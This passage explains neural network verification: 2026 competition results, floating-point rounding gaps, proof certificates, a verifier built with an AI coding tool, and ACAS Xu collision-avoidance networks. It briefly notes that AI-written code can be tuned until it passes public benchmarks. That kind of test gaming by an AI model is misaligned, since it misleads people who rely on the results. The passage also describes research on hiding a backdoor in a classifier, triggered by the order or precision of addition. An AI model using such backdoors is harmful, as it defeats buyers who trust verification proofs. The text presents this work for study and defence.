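Training for provable robustness greatly lowers standard accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The competition network was trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with training on deliberately altered images, and reached 57 percent standard accuracy and 35 percent certified accuracy at radius 8/255. Classifiers trained only for accuracy commonly exceed 95 percent on the same photographs, but they usually have almost no provable robustness at this radius. A wider version of the certified network performed about the same, with about 58 percent standard accuracy and 35 percent certified accuracy.

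Better verifiers would not close much of the gap between 57 and 35 percent, because verification ran out of time on only 1.3 percent of the test images. On roughly 20 percent of the test images, the network gives the right answer for the original and a wrong one for some permitted alteration. Only changes to training could reduce these failures.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares verifiers under common conditions. Whoever proposes a benchmark supplies the networks and properties and sets a time limit for each instance, with the limits normally totaling at most six hours per benchmark. Teams choose one of several cloud machines of equal cost, and they earn no bonus for finishing before the time limit. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so every benchmark has the same weight regardless of how many instances it contains.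 A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it.

In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table compares the top four tools and SuperSimple, using the figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
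| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck finished second and received no penalties for wrong answers, though the lack of penalties doesn't prove that its code is sound.

The winner settled 94 percent of the instances, but that rate doesn't predict how often a verifier will succeed on networks from industry. Participants vote on the benchmarks, and they have little reason to vote for ones that their tools can't read. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters each. Some designers, however, removed easy instances, as in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which excludes images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple proved none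 of that benchmark's 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and found 33 counterexamples.

Small vision transformers account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unresolved, and four image-classifier benchmarks account for another 113.

### Why size is a poor guide

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in these results, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties. The time limit was six hours for the whole benchmark, an average of 20 minutes per property. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and each proof applies only to altered versions of one photograph.

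α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60 instances in the benchmark built from the certified networks, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Its designer had selected them for difficulty. Eighteen were properties that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed about six minutes on average.

The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as VGG-16. Their designers made them easier to analyse by using only two or three layers and a simpler kind of normalisation. They classify about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the properties permit changes of just 1/255. The winner settled 123 of 200 instances.

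Transformers are hard to bound because of attention, the operation by which one part of the input influences how the network processes another. Attention computes weights from the input and multiplies them by other values computed from the input. The trained parameters are constant, but the expression still contains products of variables, the same difficulty that arises when a network's own weights are unknown. Splitting into cases also helps less, because fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes that neuron exactly linear, but a product of variables stays nonlinear even when their ranges are narrowed.

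ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This could be an advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it. A claimed proof earns points unless somebody produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had discarded most images for which a strong attack found one. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its 200 claimed proofs need independent checking. They also affected the ranking. Because ACT received the full 100 points, α,β-CROWN's share fell to 61.5, and that drop accounts for most of the points it lost in the regular track.

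The type of neuron also matters. In the traffic-sign benchmark, many weights and activations can only be 1 or −1, so a tiny change in the input can switch a neuron's output from one value to the other. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Memory limits the size of the networks that bound propagation can handle, because the method stores a coefficient for each pair of quantities it relates. For one layer, connecting 4,096 neurons to 150,528 inputs takes about 2.5 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, and the GPU that most competitors used has 24 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that standard implementations keep the weights and these coefficients on one processor. It adapts two techniques that developers use to train large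 models across several processors. This addresses the memory shortage but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

### Language models

Results for language models so far concern small models and narrow properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It tries to certify that the model's next-token prediction, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Replacing one word with another usually changes these numbers by far more, so such a certificate doesn't cover other wordings.

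The method also falls short of a proof, because it estimates part of the bound from samples and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 percent at the same radius, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests found no errors in 150 checks on GPT-2 and 300 on BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters. Choosing the factor this way is sensible engineering, but it doesn't guarantee that 2 is enough for a new prompt.

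Zonotopes can also be used to bound the outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models and explains that, at larger scales, the best tools usually give sound but incomplete answers. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen work towards representing sets of values for large GPT models.

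*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make it easier to verify. It replaces a small circuit that handles quotation marks in a GPT-2-scale model with a symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model under constraints that stop it from bypassing the program. For 1,280 fixed prompts and a limited set of candidate tokens, the paper proves that the circuit is functionally equivalent to its reference program and that its decisions survive small continuous changes. The paper states that it does not verify unmodified GPT-2. Running the model on each prompt would be enough to check its choices there, but testing could not have established the guarantee about continuous changes.

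## Checking that the proof covers the program that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, with exact sums and products. The deployed program keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so a property can hold for the function and fail for the program. Bugs in the verifier are a separate problem and need a different remedy. They can make it report a proof of something that is false even in exact arithmetic.

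### The order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Single precision, which is more common for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about 7 decimal digits. When an exact result needs more digits, the computer rounds it.

From 2^53 to 2^54, double precision can store only even whole numbers. Under the usual rounding rule 2^53 + 1 becomes 2^53, so the order of a three-term sum changes the result:

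(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Szász and colleagues use this sum as an example. They also give a similar example for precision, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products, in an order that the network's developer rarely chooses. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the program processes together). A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors. If it combines their partial sums in whatever order they finish, the same input can give slightly different outputs on the same machine, even with fixed weights.

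Rounding does not violate property A, because the example network's output in single precision is off by less than a millionth, and its true maximum of 2 leaves a margin of 0.5.

Rounding can break a property that holds by only a slim margin. If the first output weight is 1.3, the maximum of y is exactly 2.6, so "y is at most 2.6" is true. But no binary fraction equals 1.3. The nearest single-precision number is slightly smaller, and the nearest double-precision number is slightly larger. The program therefore returns about 2.5999999 at (1, 1) in single precision, but its double-precision result exceeds 2.6 by less than 10^-16. An excess that small is usually harmless, but a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a tiny error can change its answer when two scores are almost equal.

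### Proved properties that fail when the program runs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a running program can misclassify images covered by a robustness proof, even when nobody has tampered with the network. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on MNIST handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. They checked robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the Gurobi solver, and then searched for images that the proof covered but the running program misclassified.

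They looked for proofs with almost no margin. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, and lowering the brightness factor by another 10^-7 would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the permitted alteration of that image that gave the correct class the smallest lead. Starting from the altered image, they made random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to the pixels and kept those that reduced the lead further.

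The experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five PyTorch implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. In 82 of the 320 cases, the search found an image that the program misclassified despite the proof. The successes per implementation ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64, with the most against Winograd, a GPU method that is faster but makes larger rounding errors. In 18 cases, the program already misclassified the image that the verifier had supplied, so no random changes were needed.

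Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 does not estimate how often proofs fail. It does show that somebody who controls the inputs can find images for which they fail.

The incomplete verifier CROWN did better on the same digits, proving robustness for 29 of the 32 original images and for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove a property that is only barely true, which gives it an accidental safety margin. Jia and Rinard defeated CROWN too, but they had to build a special network to do it. They set one neuron's bias so that, in exact arithmetic, its input could reach zero but never exceed it. CROWN merges consecutive linear steps into one, while the program carries them out separately, and the difference in rounding switched the neuron on and changed the predicted class.

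Szász and colleagues extended this second kind of attack by hiding a backdoor in an MNIST classifier that is triggered by the way the computer adds numbers, not by the input image. One neuron adds up 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. Added from left to right, these sum to 512. If the computer starts with 2^53, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the sum is 0. The neuron is connected to the rest of the network so that a sum of 0 changes the predicted class.

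An easier version of the trigger worked in ordinary software. With PyTorch on a GPU, the classifier correctly labeled 0.11 percent of test images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at once. With Flux, a Julia library, on a CPU, the pattern was reversed.

Szász and his co-workers then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten detected this easier backdoor but missed both the version with 512 ones and a backdoor that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. The 512-ones version never activated in any of the eight environments tested, so that miss concerns a failure that is possible but was not observed. The precision backdoor did activate, with 0.11 percent accuracy in single precision and 98.11 percent in double.

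A normally trained network is very unlikely to contain a neuron like this. The result matters most to a buyer who relies on a proof when accepting a network from a supplier.

### Remedies for rounding

Many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors. When they compute an interval, they round the lower end down and the upper end up, so that it always contains the exact result. For (2^53 + 1) − 2^53, this gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact result, 1, and the 0 that the deployed program may return. But a verifier that computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 instead does no rounding and gets exactly 1. This is mathematically correct, but it excludes the program's possible result of 0.

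Szász and colleagues therefore separate theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the program. This guarantee does not apply if the order is unknown or varies, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. By Szász and colleagues' standard, that soundness would carry over to a product only if PyRAT's analysis covers the way the product computes.

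A verifier doesn't have to find the worst order to be safe against it, though. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, to about

(n − 1) × u × S,

where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2^-24 in single precision. A single-precision version of the 512-ones neuron uses 2^24 in place of 2^53, so S is about 2^25 and the error limit is over 1,000. A verifier that added this allowance could not rule out a sum of 0, and it would correctly refuse to report a proof. For an ordinary neuron with 784 inputs, whose products have absolute values that add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0005. These allowances grow from layer to layer, so the verifier would lose some properties that are true by a slim margin. The formula also doesn't apply directly to methods such as Winograd, which compute different sums. Jia and Rinard recommend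 that the developers of a sound verifier state which implementations its results cover.

Another common idea is to prove slightly more than one needs, for example robustness to changes of 0.1 to claim it for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing by itself, because nobody has shown that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. The argument is valid once someone shows this. The example network's output is at most 2 in exact arithmetic, and the program's output differs from the exact value by less than a millionth, so the program satisfies property A.

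Quantised networks avoid floating point by rounding weights and activations to multiples of a fixed step, which the hardware stores as integers. Integer addition gives the same result in every order, so a verifier can analyse exactly the arithmetic that the program performs. Jia and Rinard also describe a way to get this benefit on floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of s and all weights are multiples of t, every exact sum of products is a multiple of st. As long as the program's error in computing the sum is less than half of st, rounding to the nearest multiple of st restores the exact sum, so all implementations get the same result.

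The proof then has to account for the size of the integers. Suppose the example network stores its inputs in hundredths, so (1, 1) becomes (100, 100), and keeps every result in 8 bits, which can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127. The sum, 200, doesn't fit. On most hardware it wraps around to −56, which the ReLU turns into 0, so y is 0 instead of 2. The claim that y is never less than x1, which is true for the original network, is therefore false for this one. Programs usually prevent this by adding up the products of 8-bit numbers in 32 bits.

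Quantisation also changes the function, so a result about the original weights may not carry over. With an output weight of 1.3, the network violates property A, but it satisfies the property when the weight is rounded to the nearest quarter, 1.25. Rounding can also make a network violate a property it satisfied before. Exact semantics don't make the verifier's search easier. For example, no tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties in 2026.

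The remaining option is to fix the environment by using one library version, one type of processor, one batch size and one order of addition. Szász and colleagues think that verifiers will need such strong assumptions to be sound in practice, because covering every environment would take too much computation. The developer gives up some speed and the freedom to move the network to other hardware. If there are few enough rounded inputs, the developer can even run the fixed program on all of them.

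### When the verifier reads a different network

Mismatches larger than rounding errors can arise before the verifier starts. Developers typically write a network in PyTorch and export it to ONNX, the file format that verifiers read. One export method runs the network on a sample input and records the operations, so it can miss a branch that the sample didn't take. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists other errors of this type, such as leaving the network in training mode or using a different convention for padding the edges of an image. The verifier may then produce a valid proof about a network that differs from the one that runs.

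TorchLean is designed to remove this gap by defining the network only once, in Lean, a programming language that is also a system for computer-checked mathematics. The same definition can be interpreted as a function on real numbers, a 32-bit floating-point calculation, or a calculation with intervals. This prevents mismatches between the definition used to run the network and the one used to prove things about it. The fast GPU routines remain outside the proof, and George and colleagues mark them as unverified.

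### Judging a counterexample that is nearly right

Rounding also makes it hard for the organisers of the verification competition to decide whether a submitted counterexample is genuine. Earlier editions let a counterexample miss the conditions of the query by a small tolerance, which, as Ladner and colleagues explain, changes the problem. The example network's output y is at most 2 on the square. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could still submit (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002, as a counterexample. The organisers could then have had to accept both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof.

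In 2026 they stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They ignored the outputs that tools submitted and ran the network themselves, using a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the input and the resulting output both met the conditions exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof was penalized. If the output missed the conditions by at most 10^-4, the counterexample went into a separate class that earned full points but did not count against tools that had claimed a proof.

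Under this rule, a tool that submits (1, 1) as a counterexample to the true claim "y is at most 2" earns full points, because the output of exactly 2 is within 10^-4 of a violation. The organisers accept this as a compromise. They point out that their reference program rounds too, so the rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on the software.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

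The organisers also count wrong answers. Their figure for each tool combines results that turned out to be false with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. These are the counts for the regular track in 2026:

| Tool | Instances settled | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
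| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

Agate's 955 errors are less alarming than they look. Its only developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and running the network exposes an invalid counterexample immediately. Ladner and colleagues don't explain NeuralSAT's 94 errors, which may include both false proofs and faulty counterexamples.

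A low error count can be weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound, because a false proof is counted only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox reports a proof if the range of outputs its search has reached contains no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, since the true range may be wider. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors of any kind.

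SoundnessBench tests verifiers' proof code with planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues made them hard to find because verifiers usually search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof, and a verifier that found one would stop before running its proof code. Testers can keep the planted inputs secret from the verifiers' developers.

In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues wrote that any claimed proof was probably due to a bug. A developer who knows this can avoid all penalties on a benchmark like this by never reporting a proof. Benchmarks that mix true and false properties, as SAT ReLU already does, are harder to exploit. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) construct problems mathematically so that the right answer is known in advance. They found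 several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in widely used verifiers.

A developer can also test the bounds that a verifier computes along the way. ACT does this by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values fall within its bounds. If a bug had led a verifier to conclude that the first hidden neuron's input, a, never exceeds 0.7, the input (1, 0) would expose the error, because a is 1 there. But this test finds only the errors that the samples reveal, and ACT still gave ten wrong answers.

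### A proof that a small program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. But Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that most verifiers supply no evidence when they report that a property holds, even though the leading tools run to more than 20,000 lines of code. (Duong and Nguyen also develop the verifier NeuralSAT.) One could try to prove the verifier's own code correct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool. The alternative is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

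Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed certificates for the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each certificate is a tree. The root contains the query, and each branching point records a split into cases. Each closed case contains a list of numbers used to show that it has no counterexample.

These numbers come from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. For property A, where a counterexample needs y above 2.5, the certificate could contain:

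| Closed case | Multipliers | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | 1 for ReLU(b) ≤ b/2 + 1, ½ for x1 ≤ 1, ½ for −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 2 for x1 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 1 for x1 ≤ 1, 1 for x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

In the second case, y = 2·x1. Since x1 ≤ 1, y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The first case also uses the straight line above the ReLU, which is valid only if b lies between −2 and 2.

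The checker first confirms that the root matches the original query. It then goes through the tree and checks that the branches at each split cover every possibility. It accepts an auxiliary inequality, such as the line above the ReLU, only if a fixed list of rules permits it. At each closed case, it multiplies, adds and checks for the contradiction. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it never has to search.

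The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug had made the verifier omit the third case, the checker would find a split on b with only one branch. If the verifier had recorded 1 instead of 2 in the second case, the sum would be y ≤ x1 + 1. The checker would reject the case because the variable wouldn't have cancelled and there would be no contradiction.

### What certificates cost

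The main drawback of proof certificates is their size, because some true properties probably have no short proof. If each closed case needs 600 numbers of 8 bytes, a proof with a million cases takes 4.8 gigabytes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that certificates tend to be extremely large, which limits their use, and presents algorithms that reduce their size and checking time.

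Some tools verify a smaller, simplified network in place of the original. A proof about the simplified network is not enough, because the simplification itself may be faulty. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) splits the proof into two parts, one about the simplified network and one showing that the result carries over to the original. Existing tools can produce the part about the simplified network. The paper presents a method for producing the other part, which it describes as the first such method. The work is preliminary.

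### Who checks the checker

Marabou's built-in checker shares some of the verifier's weaknesses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that the checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can make a correct case fail the check. Isac and colleagues handle this by warning the user, who can ask another solver for a replacement proof of that one case. Rounding could also, in principle, make the checker accept a sum that doesn't quite produce a contradiction.

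Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of unlimited length, which is slower but keeps rounding from affecting the check. They had only started to prove the checker correct in that paper. They finished the proof in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), which includes a computer-checked proof of Farkas' lemma. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

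TorchLean applies the same approach to the bound-propagation methods that now win competitions. It treats an outside verifier's result as a certificate and checks that certificate against TorchLean's own definition of the network. For the claim that the example network's output is never less than x1, the certificate could consist of little more than the two slopes of 0.5 that make the lower bound exactly 0. Such slopes can be checked in one pass of simple arithmetic, although finding good ones takes an optimiser. Lean accepts a proof only after a small core program has checked each step, so the user has to trust that core but doesn't have to trust the optimiser. George and colleagues also mention earlier work by Brucker and Stell (2023), who import networks into the proof assistant Isabelle and prove properties there.

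An exact certificate about the real-valued network does not cover rounding errors in the deployed program. TorchLean can also state properties in 32-bit arithmetic, but its GPU routines are unverified, so anyone who deploys the network on a GPU has to assume that those routines behave as the definition requires.

### A verifier written by an AI tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that a programmer lets an AI tool write the code and judges it mainly by whether it works.

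Vibecheck's record was better than that of much hand-written software. It isn't in the list of tools with wrong answers, while nnenum, an older verifier from the same laboratory, has 58. This is some evidence of reliability, because a tool that settles 3,108 instances has many chances to contradict a real counterexample. But SobolBox has the same kind of evidence for its 204 unsound proofs. Public benchmarks are also a weaker test of code that an AI tool can keep adjusting until it passes them, and they won't reveal bugs that they don't trigger.

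People usually trust a verifier partly because they know who wrote it and how carefully others have checked its code. AI tools weaken both reasons because they can write code much faster than anyone can read it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes one response in ordinary software. AI agents wrote security programs, including cryptography and the internet protocol TLS 1.3, in a language designed for formal proof, and an automatic prover determined whether the code was correct.

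Certificates would allow the same division of labour for neural network verifiers, with less to prove. An AI tool could rewrite the search and the bound propagation repeatedly, and nobody would have to prove that code correct, because the checker would examine each answer. A bug could waste time or lead to a rejected certificate, but it could not produce an accepted proof of a false property unless the checker was faulty too. The 2026 competition didn't require certificates from any tool, though its organisers name them as a longer-term goal. Until then, the basis for trusting a "proved" from Vibecheck or α,β-CROWN is that nobody has found a counterexample so far.

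## Replacing a lookup table with a verified network

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is unusually well suited to verification because its networks are small, have only five inputs, and replace a table that already lists the right answer for millions of situations. It is therefore a good test of how closely a verified network can match the table it replaces.

### From hundreds of gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes

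The table comes from an optimisation in which engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty and computed a score for every advisory in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a situation by seven numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second).

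The full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing some entries where the scores vary smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. A modern computer handles this easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted something that runs on existing equipment. Julian and his co-workers thought anything below 120 megabytes would be small enough.

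Simpler compression methods were too inaccurate. Linear regression's typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2.02 percent of situations.

The two best scores are often close together, so a small error in the network's output can change the advice. The system doesn't know exactly where the intruder is and averages the scores over several likely positions, so it needs the scores themselves. This ruled out training the network to output only the best advisory, which would have avoided the problem. Julian and colleagues instead trained it on the scores, with a heavier penalty for errors that make the best advisory look worse or another one look better. For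 the turning advisories, this raised agreement with the table from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent.

A single network was also 50 times slower than looking up values in the table, and with up to 30 intruders the system may need hundreds of evaluations per second. The solution was to train 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five numbers as inputs, and only one network runs at a time. The small networks in this paper have 270 ReLUs each, while the prototypes that Katz and colleagues verified have 300. Forty-five networks of the larger size still fit into about 2.4 megabytes.

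The researchers then compared the networks with an updated version of the table in ten million simulated encounters:

| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of reversing an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

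The first set of networks had 25 percent more near collisions than the table, and Julian and his co-workers removed the difference with two changes to the training. First, they trained the networks on scores without the penalty that the table applies to "clear of conflict" if the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and added the penalty afterwards with ordinary code. The penalty starts abruptly, and a continuous network reproduces a sudden jump badly. Second, they prepared the networks for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight, for example to avoid ending a strong alert too early.

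The final networks did about as well as the table. They had 21 fewer near collisions per ten million encounters, which could be due to chance, and they still reversed their advice slightly more often. But the advice now depends on the penalty and the adjustments as well as the networks, so a proof about the networks' raw scores covers the advice only if the property includes those steps.

### The ten properties in 2017 and 2026

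Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 prototypes. These networks score each advisory, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score.

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself, which flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Another property forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

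Property 9 concerns a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak right" and five seconds until loss of vertical separation. It covers every situation in which

- the intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away,
- its direction is between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, or about 8 to 23 degrees to one side of straight ahead,
- its heading is within 0.01 radians of exactly opposite,
- the aircraft flies at 100 to 150 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 150.

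In all of these, the network has to drop its earlier advice and recommend "strong left".

In 2017 Reluplex timed out on property 1 for four of the 45 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original running times for the ten properties ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. According to Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), Stanley Bak and his co-workers produced the first verifier that could handle the first four properties within ten minutes per case, in 2020. That verifier still needed 1.7 hours for property 7.

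The 2026 competition had 186 instances, because the first four properties applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. The published results begin with 45 instances that all hold, apparently property 1 on each network, and PyRAT settled each in less than three seconds. Both computers and algorithms have improved since 2017, so the times don't show how much each contributed to the gain. But even SuperSimple, which never splits into cases, settled 92 of the 186.

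The 139 proofs also look reliable, since five different tools reported all of them. But none had to supply a certificate, so this shows only that the tools agree.

### What the 47 failures mean

Verifiers have settled all 186 questions about whether an ACAS Xu network satisfies a given property, and in a quarter of them the network violates the property. The networks are often called verified, but "analysed" would be more accurate. The benchmark still consists of the 2017 prototypes, including their failures, so these networks are not evidence that anyone has produced a collision-avoidance network that meets all ten properties.

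How serious a failure is depends on the property. Most of the 47 probably come from the overly strict requirement about "clear of conflict" and distant, slow intruders, which 35 networks already failed in 2017. (The 2017 and 2026 lists may not match exactly. Jia and Rinard mention that another team found rounding errors occasionally led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.) The input on which one network's advice contradicted the original table is harder to excuse. To certify these networks, someone would have to examine each failure and either retrain the network or explain why the property was wrong.

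The 139 successes are also limited because the properties describe only a few kinds of encounter. Jia and Rinard built their own table of 860,672 situations for one network, and only 60 of these (0.007 percent) satisfy the conditions of property 9. The other properties have different and sometimes larger input sets, but ten properties written by hand can't specify the right advice for every situation.

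Checking new properties can also reveal new failures. The competition's second track had 50 monotonicity instances for ACAS Xu networks, and all 50 had counterexamples. These may not be faults, because Ladner and colleagues don't describe the requirement and a good avoidance policy need not be monotone. But they do show that the original ten properties imply little about the networks' other behavior.

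### Agreement at the entries and between them

Requiring the network to do what the table does is a much more complete specification than any list of properties. This can mean agreement at the stored entries or at every input, and a network can match the table at the stored entries but differ from it elsewhere. Satisfying the ten properties doesn't guarantee either kind of agreement.

A developer can check that the network agrees with the table's entries without a verifier, by running it on all 120 million situations and comparing the results. The large ACAS Xu network recommends something different from the table in 2.02 percent of them, or about 2.4 million situations. So the unqualified claim that the networks reproduce the table is false, although the simulations suggest that the differences do little harm on average.

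Agreement at every input is a different matter, as the example network shows. If x2 is 0, both hidden neurons receive x1 and the output is

y = 2·ReLU(x1).

Suppose a table stores this output at only two points, with the value 0 at x1 = −1 and the value 2 at x1 = 1. The network matches both entries. A program that uses the table has to fill in the values between them, and if it interpolates linearly, it returns x1 + 1. At x1 = 0 this gives 1, while the network gives 0. The difference between the two is 1 − |x1|, which is largest halfway between the entries, so comparing them only at the entries can't detect it.

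The real ACAS Xu system uses the nearest table entry instead of drawing straight lines between entries, so its scores are constant around each entry and jump at the midpoint between neighbouring entries that differ. In the example, the table's output would jump from 0 to 2 at x1 = 0, and just to the right of that point it would differ from the network's output by almost 2. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce these jumps exactly, and any realistic claim about the scores between entries needs a tolerance.

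### Proving a bound cell by cell

Proving that the network's output stays within a tolerance of the table's means dividing the inputs into cells and checking each one. Suppose the example table has the values 0, 0, 0.8 and 2 at x1 = −1, −0.4, 0.4 and 1, with straight lines between these entries. The network should stay within 0.5 of the table everywhere.

| Cell | Network | Table | Largest difference |
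|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 2·ReLU(x1) | x1 + 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 2·x1 | 2·x1 | 0 |

The two outer cells are easy to verify because no neuron switches inside them. The network and the table are both linear there, and two linear functions that agree at both ends of an interval agree throughout.

In the middle cell, the network and the table both stay between 0 and 0.8, which shows only that they differ by at most 0.8. So the verifier splits the cell at x1 = 0, where the neurons switch. The difference is linear on each half, so its largest value is at an end of one of the halves. It is 0 at x1 = −0.4 and x1 = 0.4, and 0.4 at x1 = 0. The bound for the whole line is therefore 0.4, and the requirement holds.

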